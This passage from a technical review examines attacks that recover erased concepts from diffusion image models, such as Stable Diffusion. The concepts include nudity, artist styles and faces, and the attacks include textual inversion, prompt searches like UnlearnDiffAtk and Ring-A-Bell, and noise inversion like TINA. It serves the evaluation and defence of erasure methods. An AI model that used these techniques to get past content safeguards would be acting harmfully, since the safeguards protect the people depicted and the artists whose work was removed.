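| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| SLD (medium strength) | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

Across all seven methods, recognition rose on average from 9.9 to 57.9 per cent for objects and from 8.2 to 65.6 per cent for faces. The version that Pham and colleagues published at ICLR 2024 gives higher averages for objects, 13.7 and 68.8 per cent, because its main text covers only four of the methods. For ESD, the object models were ESD-u models, so the test does more than undo edits to cross-attention.

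Styles came back most consistently. Fifty participants rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture had the same style as five genuine works. Pictures from the erased models averaged 1.31 when prompted with the artist's name and 3.7 with the learned embedding. Results for explicit content varied more. The average count of exposed body parts rose from 26 to 171, but for Selective Amnesia it rose only from 2.5 to 5, and that model was also worse at generating unrelated concepts.

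Pham and colleagues concluded that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", but their table supports a weaker claim. Negative Prompt and SLD are a useful benchmark because they leave the original model's weights unchanged, so everything it learned is still there. Inversion recovers objects from these two at an average of 78 per cent, the same as the original model prompted by name, and from the five weight-edited models at 50 per cent. The weight edits therefore made recovery less successful, though the comparison is rough because the searches differed. For faces the gap is much smaller, 73 against 63 per cent.

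The averages also combine very different results for individual objects. After erasure with ESD, parachutes returned in 94.2 per cent of pictures, close to the original 96.2 per cent, but golf balls returned in only 28.6 per cent. Forget-Me-Not's average of 44.6 per cent combines three objects at or near zero (chain saw, church and English springer spaniel) with seven that average 64 per cent. Pham and colleagues found that in those three cases the erased model also drew unrelated things badly, and a model that can draw little of anything will resist recovery but isn't fit for release.

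A low recovery rate does not show that the edit destroyed the features either. For UCE, inversion recovered the French horn in 99.4 per cent of pictures but the golf ball in only 18.6 per cent. Yet someone who can supply any embedding can usually reverse UCE's edit, as the previous section showed. It is more likely that the search failed, or that one made-up word passed through the text encoder could not reach the right input.

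### Why the authors compared erasure to an input filter

Pham and colleagues thought the erased models behaved like input filters, which block certain inputs and let everything else through, even though most of the edits had changed the weights. Part of the evidence is that, as the table shows, a learned embedding can still produce a concept when its name no longer does. They also took some of the embeddings learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased and tried them in the original Stable Diffusion, where they produced his style as well.

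The embedding also produces Van Gogh's style in the original model, which makes it less likely that the search exploited some accident of the edited weights. The edit seems to have changed the model's response to the name and left its response to other inputs much the same. Pham and colleagues described this as "remapping the concept in token space" in the first version of their paper. In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that "some degree of input filtering is occurring".

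In their appendix, they express this in terms of probability. Let $x$ be an image of the concept and $y$ an input. They believe that erasure methods lower $P_\theta(x \mid y)$ only for certain $y$ (guidance-based avoidance), whereas a robust method would lower the marginal probability $P_\theta(x)$ (destruction-based removal). The marginal probability is intractable to compute. The experiments are consistent with avoidance but do not measure the marginal probability, since every recovered image came from an input designed to produce it.

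### Recovery or description

A learned embedding may only describe the concept. A detailed enough input might produce a dog from fur, paws and snouts, or a golf ball from a white sphere covered in small dimples, and either image would count as a recovery in the test.

Some results suggest that the example pictures do contribute. With SLD in place, the learned embedding produced recognisable chain saws in 86.6 per cent of pictures, compared with 68.6 per cent for the unedited model prompted with the name. Participants in the style study rated recovered pictures higher than the original model's. Knowledge that survived an edit can't explain why the recovered pictures did better than the original model's, so the extra likeness must come from the examples or from a better-chosen input. A fairer baseline is textual inversion on the *unedited* model, using the same pictures. Pham and colleagues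 made this kind of comparison, using CLIP to measure how closely generated images reproduced the example concept and how well it could be placed in new scenes. The erased models came close to the original on both measures.

One control is to limit the size of the embedding. Pham and colleagues learned a single word embedding of 768 numbers. The latent of one example picture has 16,384, so the embedding is far too small to store even one picture, and most of the visible detail has to come from the model. The embedding is still large enough to hold a description, because at 16 bits per number it holds about as much data as 250 words of English. A tester can start with one vector and add more until the concept returns. If it returns only with several vectors, that is weaker evidence that the model kept it.

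As another control, the tester can learn the embedding from some pictures and compare the generated images with held-out ones. Generated images that resemble only the training examples suggest copying. If the examples show churches only from the front and the model can then draw a convincing nave, that knowledge must have come from the model. The object classifier is a weaker form of this check, because it recognises the category in general and does not compare each result with the 30 examples. Placing the learned concept in new scenes is also a partial check, but the model may have taken the rest of the scene from the prompt.

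The most direct control is a concept that the model never learned. Pham and colleagues first ran textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times in searches of LAION-5B, a large public collection of web images and captions. Gwen Stacy appeared rarely, and Spider-Man 2099 did not appear at all. Inversion worked much worse for the last two. They then trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without the zero. Inversion again worked worse for the missing digit.

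These results are evidence against the idea that textual inversion can produce any image. Stable Diffusion has learned a lot about Spider-Man, yet one embedding could not easily make it generate an unfamiliar version of him. The digit model trained without zeros had still learned from the curves of 6, 8 and 9. But that small model had very few parts to combine, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous range of pictures and may be much better at combining what it has learned into something new. The characters were also a harder test, because getting a costume right takes more precision than getting a classifier to label an image as a golf ball.

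Pham and colleagues presented both controls as sample pictures, without success rates, so readers can't subtract the control from the main result. If inversion could make a never-learned object recognisable in, say, 30 per cent of pictures, Selective Amnesia's 40 per cent would be weak evidence that the concept had survived. ESD's 94 per cent for parachutes would still be hard to explain unless the model had retained a good deal of information about parachutes. The doubt is more serious for styles, because a model trained on thousands of other painters can already produce thick brushstrokes and swirling skies, and an embedding may only need to combine them.

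Lu and colleagues later used textual inversion as one of several tests in their 2025 comparison, which the section on visual context takes up.

### Searching for words

Textual inversion produces an embedding that usually corresponds to no word, so it can't be typed as a prompt. Other tests search for actual prompts. This is harder for gradient methods because a prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be changed gradually from "horse" to "house". The gradient can still indicate which replacements are likely to lower the loss, so the search tries those, keeps the ones that do, and repeats.

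Two such tests appear in many erasure papers. Prompting4Debugging, by Chin and colleagues, uses the original model as a guide. In the notation used for ESD, where $\theta^*$ denotes the original weights and $\theta$ the edited ones, the search has the form that *AEGIS* gives for attacks of this kind:

$$\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_e, t)\big\|^2,$$

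where $c_e$ is a prompt that names the erased concept and $c$ may differ from it in only a limited number of positions. The aim is a prompt that makes the erased model respond as the original did to the name. The original model therefore supplies the answer at every step, so a success is only weak evidence of practical danger.

UnlearnDiffAtk, by Zhang and colleagues, does not need the original model. It starts from a picture of the concept and searches for words that help the erased model estimate the noise added to the picture. It uses the same loss as textual inversion but restricts the solution to words. This makes a successful attack more practical and reduces the information that the tester can pass to the model through the prompt. But a few odd tokens can still describe a concept, as an ordinary description can, so it remains unclear whether the model kept the concept or assembled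 it from parts.

Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts without using the erased model. It uses a text encoder to work out how mentioning a concept changes a prompt's embedding, then looks for other words that produce a similar change. The tester then tries the resulting prompts on the erased model. Because the search needs no gradients from the image model, it can also be used to attack a hosted service. A success shows that the edit missed wording close in meaning to the concept's name. A failure is less informative, because the search had no information about what the edit had blocked.

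The benefit of using gradients depends on which of these tests are compared. For the same number of positions, the best free embeddings can always match the best words on the loss used in the search, because every word has an embedding. A search guided by the erased model should also do better than one that never uses it, if both have enough time. Measuring that difference properly would require running UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell on the same erased model with the same starting prompts.

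Success is also measured differently across these tests. Pham and colleagues counted recognisable objects in 500 pictures from each learned embedding. A prompt search may instead rely on one random seed, which sets the starting noise, and the prompt it finds may fail with another seed. Finding such a prompt still shows that the erased model can produce the concept, but not that it will do so reliably with that prompt.

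*On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes RECORD, another search over words. RECORD goes through a prompt one token at a time. At each position, it samples random tokens to estimate the gradient, shortlists the vocabulary words that best match the direction the gradient indicates, and selects the one with the lowest loss as the proposed replacement. In one example, it recovers Van Gogh's style from a model edited with Ablating Concepts.

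The geometry of embeddings suggests that an edit may leave very many inputs that recover the concept, rather than a few that a developer could find and block. In the toy example, the input $(10,-9)$ recovered the concept exactly. Suppose an embedding had 768 numbers and the layer used only the first two. Every embedding that begins with 10 and −9 would then work, whatever the other 766 numbers were, and the distance from a starting point to the nearest one would depend only on the first two coordinates. Real networks are not this simple, but they can also produce nearly the same picture from very many different inputs. The original model probably had this property before the edit.

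A developer who blocks each embedding that recovers the concept as it is found may therefore miss others nearby. The control with unknown concepts also becomes more important, because a search that can reach a golf ball from almost any starting point might just as easily reach something the model never saw.

### Newer methods under the same tests

The Concept Inversion study tested models from 2023, and researchers have since developed erasure methods specifically to resist such searches. *AEGIS*, from February 2026, gives some idea of the progress by reporting how often UnlearnDiffAtk brought back nudity in versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and how often the benchmark's prompts did so before any search. AdvUnlearn is an earlier method that includes adversarial prompts in its training. The "new target" is the replacement concept, which *AEGIS* optimises instead of picking by hand.

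| Erased model | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.42% | 76.05% |
| AdvUnlearn | 15.45% | 64.79% |
| ESD with the new target | 6.38% | 26.06% |
| AdvUnlearn with the new target | 1.41% | 5.63% |

ESD still fails badly three years after its release. AdvUnlearn does only a little better in this test, although it was trained to resist adversarial prompts. Changing the target helps both. The combination in the last row brings the success rate far below 40.3 per cent, the lowest average recovery rate in the Concept Inversion table, though the two tests used different concepts and searches.

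The table also gives a rough measure of what gradients add over fixed prompts. In each row, the search multiplied the number of successes by about four. However, the share of previously failing prompts on which the search succeeded falls as the erasure improves. If the second column includes prompts that already worked, this share was 70 per cent for ESD but only 4 per cent for AdvUnlearn with the new target. The 4 per cent figure is based on few successes, since the percentages are consistent with a set of about 142 prompts, in which the search would have raised the count from two to eight.

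The 5.63 per cent also does not show whether the model lost the concept, because UnlearnDiffAtk searches for words, and an embedding search has more freedom. A method trained against one kind of search may also resist it without removing much of the concept. For Van Gogh's style, *AEGIS* claims a reduction of about 24 per cent in the success of Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk, which suggests that the benefit extends beyond explicit content.

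Not all recent work puts recovery first. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, September 2026) leads with how much explicit content the erased model still produces, how well its pictures match the target's name, and how well it preserves the quality of other images. Those figures can improve even if the model responds just as before to an embedding found by search.

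## Tests that bypass text and search for the starting noise

Searches for prompts and embeddings change only the model's text input. A user with the weights can also set the starting noise, so several groups have tested whether a model can still generate an erased concept when they choose that noise. They find the noise by running the sampler backwards from a picture of the concept.

### Running the sampler backwards

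These tests rely on a deterministic sampler, usually DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which adds no fresh noise along the way. With the same weights and prompt, the same starting noise always gives the same picture. At each step DDIM uses the network's prediction to estimate the clean latent, then mixes a smaller amount of the predicted noise back in:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)}{a_t}, \qquad z_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,\hat z_0 + b_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t).$$

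Rearranging these equations gives the step in the other direction, from a cleaner latent to a noisier one:

$$z_t = \frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}\,z_{t-1} + \Big(b_t - \frac{a_t\,b_{t-1}}{a_{t-1}}\Big)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t).$$

The equation is hard to solve for $z_t$ because $z_t$ appears on both sides. The network needs $z_t$ as input to predict the noise in it. Standard DDIM inversion uses the prediction at $z_{t-1}$ instead. Neighbouring latents are similar, so each step introduces only a small error, but the errors accumulate.

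The tester encodes a picture of the concept as $z_0$, applies the backward step repeatedly to reach the starting noise $z_T$, and then runs the same erased model forwards from $z_T$. If the concept reappears, it counts as recovered. Standard inversion only runs the network, so it needs the weights but not gradients.

### Why reconstruction alone proves little

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting noise has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the picture's latent. Unlike a learned embedding, it can store a whole picture, so an erased concept may come back because the tester put it in the noise.

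An extreme case makes this clear. Take a network that has learned nothing and predicts zero noise for every input. The second term of the backward step disappears, each step multiplies the latent by $a_t/a_{t-1}$, and the result is

$$z_T = a_T\, z_0,$$

a faint copy of the picture. Running forwards divides by the same factors and returns $z_0$ exactly. This network reconstructs every picture perfectly, including pictures of things that no model has ever seen.

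A trained network works differently but shares the basic property. With small enough steps and a smooth network, deterministic sampling is one-to-one, so every latent has a starting noise that leads to it, whatever the network has learned. Learning affects how much of the noise leads to each kind of picture. In the invented example from earlier, destruction-based removal cut dogs to one in 100,000 unprompted pictures. One random starting noise in 100,000 would still lead to a dog, and inversion from a picture of a dog would find such a noise directly. The test result would count as a recovery even though the erasure had made dogs extremely rare.

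This problem affects how *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) interprets inversion results. The paper classifies the erasure as "short-term forgetting" if the concept's images can be reproduced, and as "long-term" forgetting if the recovered latents deviate from the original ones. But accurate inversion should reproduce the images in nearly any model. Deviating latents are more informative, though they show only that the edit changed the path from noise to image.

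A tester therefore needs evidence beyond the reconstruction. They can check whether the recovered noise looks like noise the sampler might draw. They can also try inversion where it should fail, on unfamiliar pictures or with a network that never learned the concept. Finally, they can start from noise close to the recovered noise and see whether new pictures of the concept appear.

### Is the recovered noise likely?

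In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, a paper at the 2025 CVPR computer vision conference, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues proposed that an erased model should have no *likely* starting noise that produces a good picture of the concept. They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and a fish called the tench. For each picture of a concept, they used inversion to estimate the starting noise, with the picture's caption as the prompt and a method that refines the estimate at every step. They then regenerated the picture from that noise.

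They measured the match between the two pictures by PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which is higher the more closely the pixels agree. For the noise, they computed its negative log-likelihood under the Gaussian distribution from which the sampler normally draws:

$$-\log p(z_T) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\|z_T\|^2, \qquad k = 16{,}384.$$

This formula depends on the noise only through its length. Random noise has a length close to $\sqrt{k} = 128$, so the formula gives a value near 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 91.

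For comparison, Rusanovsky and colleagues also inverted ordinary photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. They divided the distance between the concept's likelihoods and those of random noise by the same distance for the photographs. A ratio near 1 means that the concept's noise is about as typical as the photographs' noise. A successful erasure should give a high ratio, and their example of a thorough erasure has a ratio of 43.

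The appendix to the preprint *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) gives these figures for churches. EraseDiff, SalUn, Scissorhands and SPM are other weight-based erasure methods.

| Model | Recognised as churches | PSNR (dB) | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96% | 28.71 | 2.06 |
| ESD | 96% | 28.76 | 2.00 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 96% | 28.75 | 1.96 |
| EraseDiff | 96% | 28.73 | 1.89 |
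| SalUn | 96% | 28.74 | 1.78 |
| Scissorhands | 96% | 28.71 | 2.17 |
| SPM | 96% | 28.74 | 2.01 |
| AdvUnlearn | 96% | 28.71 | 2.02 |

Rusanovsky and colleagues concluded that none of the methods had truly erased its concept. The table fits that conclusion, but it would look much the same if the test could not detect removal. Seven quite different edits changed the PSNR by no more than 0.05 dB. The limit on quality probably comes from the encoder and decoder, which these methods do not change. The highest ratio in these results, across all six concepts, is 2.43, for parachutes after ESD, and the unedited model scores 2.17 on the same pictures.

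The ratio is also hard to interpret on its own. Rusanovsky and colleagues say that a value below 1 suggests something is wrong with the model, but the unedited model scores 0.52 for tench. The term "likely" is also relative. In a model that EraseDiff had edited to erase nudity, the recovered noise averaged about 24,400 on the scale above, some 12 standard deviations from random noise. The ordinary photographs averaged 24,900, which is even further away, so a user drawing starting noise at random would practically never get either.

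There is a deeper problem, which is that likely noise doesn't imply a likely picture. For a one-to-one sampler the two are related by

$$\log p(z_0) = \log p(z_T) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z_T}{\partial z_0}\right|.$$

The last term measures how much the sampler stretches or squeezes the space around the picture, and the test omits it. In the dog example, the one noise in 100,000 that still leads to a dog can have an ordinary length. The likelihood check would detect the faint copy in the zero-prediction example, because the copy is far too short, but it can't distinguish avoidance from destruction.

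Rusanovsky and colleagues also showed that one picture has many starting noises. They began with unrelated photographs, adjusted the latent of each until the decoder turned it into the target picture, and inverted the adjusted latents to get starting noises. For each of five pictures per concept, they found at least ten well-separated noises that nearly reproduced it, and suggested that full erasure "may be intractable". However, the different latents come from the decoder, before the erased network is used. The noises have almost the same spread in the unedited model. For Van Gogh pictures, the average cosine distance between them is 0.61 in both the unedited model and ESD.

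The preprint also reports a test with an unfamiliar picture. A photograph of a church was cut into small patches, shuffled, and inverted in a model with churches erased. The reconstruction was poor, with a PSNR of 15 dB, and the noise was less likely than for the intact church (23,890 against 23,050). This kind of inversion therefore does not reproduce every image equally well. But the control is a single scrambled image, which no model would be expected to generate. Doubling one refinement setting also lowered the PSNR for an intact church from 26.3 to 16.9 dB, so a low score can result from the procedure as well as the picture.

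### TINA: an empty prompt and an exact backward step

If a test uses a caption that names the concept, the result still depends on the model's edited response to words. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) left the prompt empty during both inversion and generation. The two predictions in classifier-free guidance are then identical, so their difference is zero and the sampler follows only the image term, which avoidance should leave unchanged.

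Standard inversion works less well without a caption. In the Van Gogh pictures that Xiang and colleagues tried, it recovered the layout but lost much of the brushwork, which they put down to errors accumulating from step to step. TINA corrects the error at each step. Write the right-hand side of the backward equation as $F(z_t)$, with $z_{t-1}$ held fixed. The correct latent is a fixed point, meaning that $F(z_t) = z_t$. TINA starts from the standard estimate and uses gradient descent to reduce

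$$\big\|F(z_t) - z_t\big\|^2$$

before moving to the next step. When ESD had erased tench, a classifier found the fish in 30 per cent of pictures after standard inversion with a text prompt, in 46 per cent after TINA with too few corrections, and in 70 per cent after the full procedure. The pictures to invert came from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the original model supplied information to the test.

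TINA's lead over text-based searches was largest where those searches failed, as they often did against the recovery-resistant methods AdvUnlearn and STEREO. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 2 per cent of cases against AdvUnlearn and none against STEREO, textual inversion in 44 and 4 per cent, and TINA in 70 and 44 per cent. For tench under STEREO, no text-based test exceeded 2 per cent, while TINA reached 72. The gap was small for nudity under AdvUnlearn, where textual inversion reached 76.8 per cent and TINA 78.9.

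Xiang and colleagues wrote that TINA's success "proves that current methods merely obscure concepts". The objection about copying fully applies here, since TINA makes inversion more accurate and so better at reconstructing any picture. Some of TINA's failures give reason to doubt that it only copies. In several Van Gogh pictures under STEREO, it recovered the composition but not the brushwork or palette. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's training had disturbed the model's internal representation of the style. That is plausible, but inaccurate inversion also keeps the layout and loses fine texture.

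### TINA+: an untrained network as a control

In August, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a control that undermines the earlier claim of proof. The control applied TINA to a denoising network with random weights, which had learned no concepts. TINA still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60 per cent of 50 pictures and Taylor Swift's face in 88 per cent. For Van Gogh, TINA scored only ten points higher after ESD than on the untrained network, and it scored lower after STEREO than on the untrained network.

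The untrained network behaved much like the zero-prediction example: the latents shrank on the way to the starting noise. When random noise really does replace a picture, the expected squared length of the latent is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = a_t^2\,\|z_0\|^2 + b_t^2\,k,$$

which moves from the picture's own value towards 16,384. TINA+ adds a penalty when the squared length falls far below this value. The penalty does not require an exact match, because a valid inversion path need not follow the average. TINA+ also skips the earliest backward steps, which are numerically fragile, by adding the appropriate amount of random noise to the picture's latent and starting from there. Skipping those steps lowered the untrained network's scores to 28 and 60 per cent, and adding the penalty lowered both to zero.

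The scores for erased models changed much less. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the concept.

| Model | Van Gogh, TINA | Van Gogh, TINA+ | Tench, TINA | Tench, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 70 | 60 | 70 | 64 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70 | 68 | – | 80 |
| STEREO | 44 | 46 | 72 | 66 |
| EraseDiff | – | – | 68 | 78 |
| SalUn | – | – | 72 | 72 |
| Scissorhands | – | – | 78 | 80 |
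| Untrained network | 60 | 0 | – | – |

The average score across all eight methods in the style test fell from 69.5 per cent with TINA to 66.8 per cent with TINA+. The five methods that both papers tested on tench averaged 72 per cent in each. TINA+ scored higher on nudity for every method, but these scores are not comparable because its percentages are consistent with a set of 118 pictures and TINA's with a set of 142. TINA+'s results are slightly weaker on style and mixed on tench, but they are better evidence because its test no longer passes a network that has learned nothing.

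TINA+'s recovery rate also varies with the erasure method, unlike in the church results above. After ESD, it recovered three celebrities' faces in 94 to 98 per cent of pictures. After STEREO, it still recovered one of the faces in 94 per cent of pictures, but the other two in only 46 and 64 per cent, while every text-based test scored zero. TINA+ also worked on PixArt, which uses a transformer and so differs in architecture from the Stable Diffusion model tested. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, TINA+ brought them back in 42 of 50 pictures.

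An untrained network is still a weak control because it can't remove noise from any picture, whereas an erased model can still denoise thousands of other things. A network trained on everything except Van Gogh might keep its latents at the right length and reconstruct his paintings from what it had learned about other painters. Pham and colleagues ran a similar test for textual inversion, using a digit model trained without zeros. None of the studies that search for the starting noise reports an equivalent test.

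As further evidence, Xiang and colleagues compare the noises recovered for four erased objects with the activations those noises produce in the middle of an ESD-edited network. The noises look alike in a two-dimensional plot, but the activations form separate clusters, one for each object. The noise therefore carries information that the network can separate by object, but this doesn't show that the network kept a concept of a parachute, because pictures of parachutes and fish differ in many ways that a general image model would register.

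### Using noise from the original model

A tester can also invert the picture on the original model and give the resulting noise to the erased model. This noise is not fitted to the erased model, which has to follow roughly the original path on its own. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) included this test in a comparison of ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that trains against adversarial prompts. The comparison used ten everyday categories, such as cats and airplanes, and counted the pictures in which an object detector found the erased category. When the prompt named the category, the detector found it in 96.1 per cent of the unedited model's pictures.

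| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the concept | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt (Ring-A-Bell) | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Noise from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Noise from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

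Receler resists adversarial prompts and partly resists learned embeddings, but inversion on the erased model brings its score to the same level as those of the other methods. Weng and colleagues learned a separate embedding for each reference picture, while the Concept Inversion study used one embedding to summarise several, so Weng's embeddings could carry more detail about a single picture. Slightly perturbing the reference pictures raised the scores of embeddings learned on the original model to 74.0 per cent for ESD and 54.2 per cent for UCE, but had little effect on the score for Receler.

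The bottom row is more informative about the edits than the row above it, where all three methods score almost the same. UCE reproduces the pictures from the original model's noise about as well as from its own, so its unprompted behaviour seems to have hardly changed, as expected if the edit works by avoidance. ESD departs further from the original path, which could reflect some loss of the concept or a general shift in how the model denoises. Testing pictures of unrelated objects would help distinguish these explanations, because a general shift should affect those pictures too.

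Weng and colleagues found that fewer pictures showed the erased concept when the prompt named it than when the prompt was empty. Even with the concept named, the rate stayed above 50 per cent for all three methods when the starting noise came from the erased model. The edit still suppresses the concept when the prompt names it, but often not strongly enough to overcome starting noise that already encodes the picture.

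IRECE, a defence they propose, gives further evidence that the noise contributes to recovery. At one step of generation, it uses cross-attention to find the part of the latent corresponding to the concept and replaces that part with fresh noise. When this noise came from the erased model with an empty prompt, recovery fell from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD, from 94.4 to 42.2 for Receler and from 94.9 to 54.4 for UCE. Much of the recovery therefore depended on information in that part of the latent. Where the concept still came back, the mask may have missed some of it, or the model may have redrawn it from the surroundings. As a safeguard, IRECE has the same weakness as a filter.

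### New pictures from nearby noise

The copying objection would lose much of its force if noise *near* the recovered noise gave new pictures of the concept. A tester could mix the recovered noise with a fresh Gaussian sample $\eta$:

$$z_T' = \sqrt{1-s^2}\;z_T + s\,\eta, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

If the recovered noise has the usual length, its mixture with unrelated noise will too, on average. At $s = 0$ the model returns the supplied picture, and at $s = 1$ it starts from unrelated noise alone. If the erased model can still draw churches, moderate values of $s$ should give churches with different towers, windows or viewpoints. If the recovered noise only carries a copy of the supplied picture, the church should blur or turn into something else. Even the unedited model will stop drawing churches at some value of $s$ when the prompt is empty, so the tester would have to compare the erased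 model with the unedited one, and ideally also with a model trained without pictures of churches.

None of these studies reports such a test. Rusanovsky and colleagues found many distant noises for a picture, but they fitted each one to that picture. Weng and colleagues varied the prompt and, with IRECE, replaced part of the latent, but they did so to remove the concept.

Whether nearby noise works also affects how dangerous recovery is in practice. Someone who inverts a picture already has it, so they gain nothing from an erased model that only reproduces it. The risk comes from variations, such as the same face or style in a new scene. Image-editing tools commonly invert a user's picture and regenerate it with a different prompt, which is why Weng and colleagues included inversion in their benchmark.

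## Tests that give visual context, add noise or steer sampling

Inversion gives the erased model a whole picture to start from, so it is hard to rule out that the model is copying that picture. Other tests supply only part of a picture, guidance toward the erased concept, or random noise. Lu and colleagues ran several of these tests on seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (NeurIPS 2025). They report that the study covers 13 concepts and more than 100,000 images.

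The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an image classifier recognised the erased object. The unedited model scores about 78 per cent. Most of the figures come from the preprint by Lu and colleagues. The preprint doesn't include the classifier guidance test, so those two rows come from an unofficial summary of their conference paper on the website Paper Notes. The summary has no value for ESD-u, and its figures match the preprint's where the two overlap.

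| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding (textual inversion) | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Prompt search (UnlearnDiffAtk) | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Inpainting | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| Finishing a picture after 5 of 50 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
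| Finishing a picture after 10 of 50 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Extra noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Classifier guidance | 45.6 | 47.8 | – | 33.3 | 30.2 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Classifier guidance with extra noise | 75.6 | 73.3 | – | 36.7 | 35.1 | 20.3 | 4.1 |
| Unrelated concepts, prompted by name | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

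Excluding inpainting, the most successful test differs from edit to edit. The learned embedding works best against RECE, finishing a picture against STEREO, the classifier with extra noise against the task-vector edit, and the prompt search against gradient ascent. RECE, at 7.2 per cent, would rank close to gradient ascent if UnlearnDiffAtk were the only test, but a learned embedding recovers RECE's target concept in 58.2 per cent of pictures.

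Results for the same edit also vary between studies. In the Concept Inversion study, Pham and colleagues recovered objects from ESD-u in 60.1 per cent of pictures, almost twice the rate Lu and colleagues found, but their rate for UCE was lower than Lu's, at 59.4 per cent. Lu and colleagues learned each embedding from 100 example pictures, while Pham and colleagues used 30. That could explain Lu's higher rate for UCE but not the lower one for ESD-u. Lu and colleagues also trained their own erased models, so the two ESD-u edits may differ in strength.

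### Completing a picture

Lu and colleagues tested models with erased concepts using inpainting, which means filling a gap in a picture to match the rest. They generated pictures of each concept with the unedited model, covered a square in the middle of each picture, and had the models with that concept erased fill it in. They reasoned that a model with no knowledge of the concept shouldn't be able to complete the picture correctly.

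The recognition rates in the table can't settle this, because the square covers only 19 per cent of the picture and the classifier is given the whole picture. A garbage truck may still be recognisable with a smudge in the middle. Lu and colleagues describe the fillings from STEREO and gradient ascent as having little or no meaningful content, yet the classifier recognised the object in more than 60 per cent of those pictures. The useful comparison would be the recognition rate with the square left blank, which the preprint doesn't report.

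They also computed CLIP scores for the square alone. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. Lu and colleagues' workshop paper had found that destructive edits inpaint much worse than edits that only avoid the concept. ESD-u doesn't fit this pattern, since they class it as avoidance and it scored below gradient ascent. The differences are also small compared with the typical standard deviation of about 3 in a single edit's scores.

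Their most striking example comes from the task-vector edit. A learned embedding recovered the target concept in only 6.2 per cent of that edit's pictures, but the same kind of model could fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*. Some knowledge of Van Gogh may have survived, but the visible part of the painting also shows the brushwork, colours and direction of the swirls, which a model good at continuing patterns could extend without knowing his style. Covering a whole golf ball and leaving only the grass would be a harder test, because the model would have to supply the object itself.

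In the second visual test, the original model starts the picture and the erased model finishes it. STEREO's result depends heavily on when the handover happens. When the original model runs 5 of the 50 steps, STEREO's recognition rate is 3.2 per cent, about the same as for gradient ascent and the task-vector edit. When it runs 10, the rate rises to 21.2 per cent, which is more than random variation given standard deviations of 1.2 and 2.2 points. ESD-u's rate rises less, from 32.5 to 36.9 per cent.

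The change may be due as much to the partly generated image as to STEREO. The broad layout settles early, so after ten steps by the original model, the erased model may have little left to do except add detail. Lu and colleagues show what the latents contain when the erased model takes over, but they don't report a recognition rate for them. If a classifier could already identify the object in a fifth of cases at that point, we would learn very little about STEREO from its 21.2 per cent.

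Gradient ascent provides a rough control. A model trained this way still draws more than half of the unrelated concepts correctly but finishes the erased one in only 3.2 per cent of cases, so a half-made picture isn't enough to make every working model produce the object. The control may be biased, because gradient ascent trains a model to make wrong predictions on pictures of the concept. The model may therefore spoil a half-made picture of a tench that a model with no knowledge of the fish would have finished. The prompt also names the concept throughout, which M-ErasureBench found reduces recovery from inverted noise, so an empty prompt might raise the scores here too.

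### Adding noise

The noise test uses neither an example picture nor the original model. The tester enters the ordinary prompt, and the sampler adds extra random noise at every step. In the notation used for DDIM, with $m$ as the multiplier, the step is

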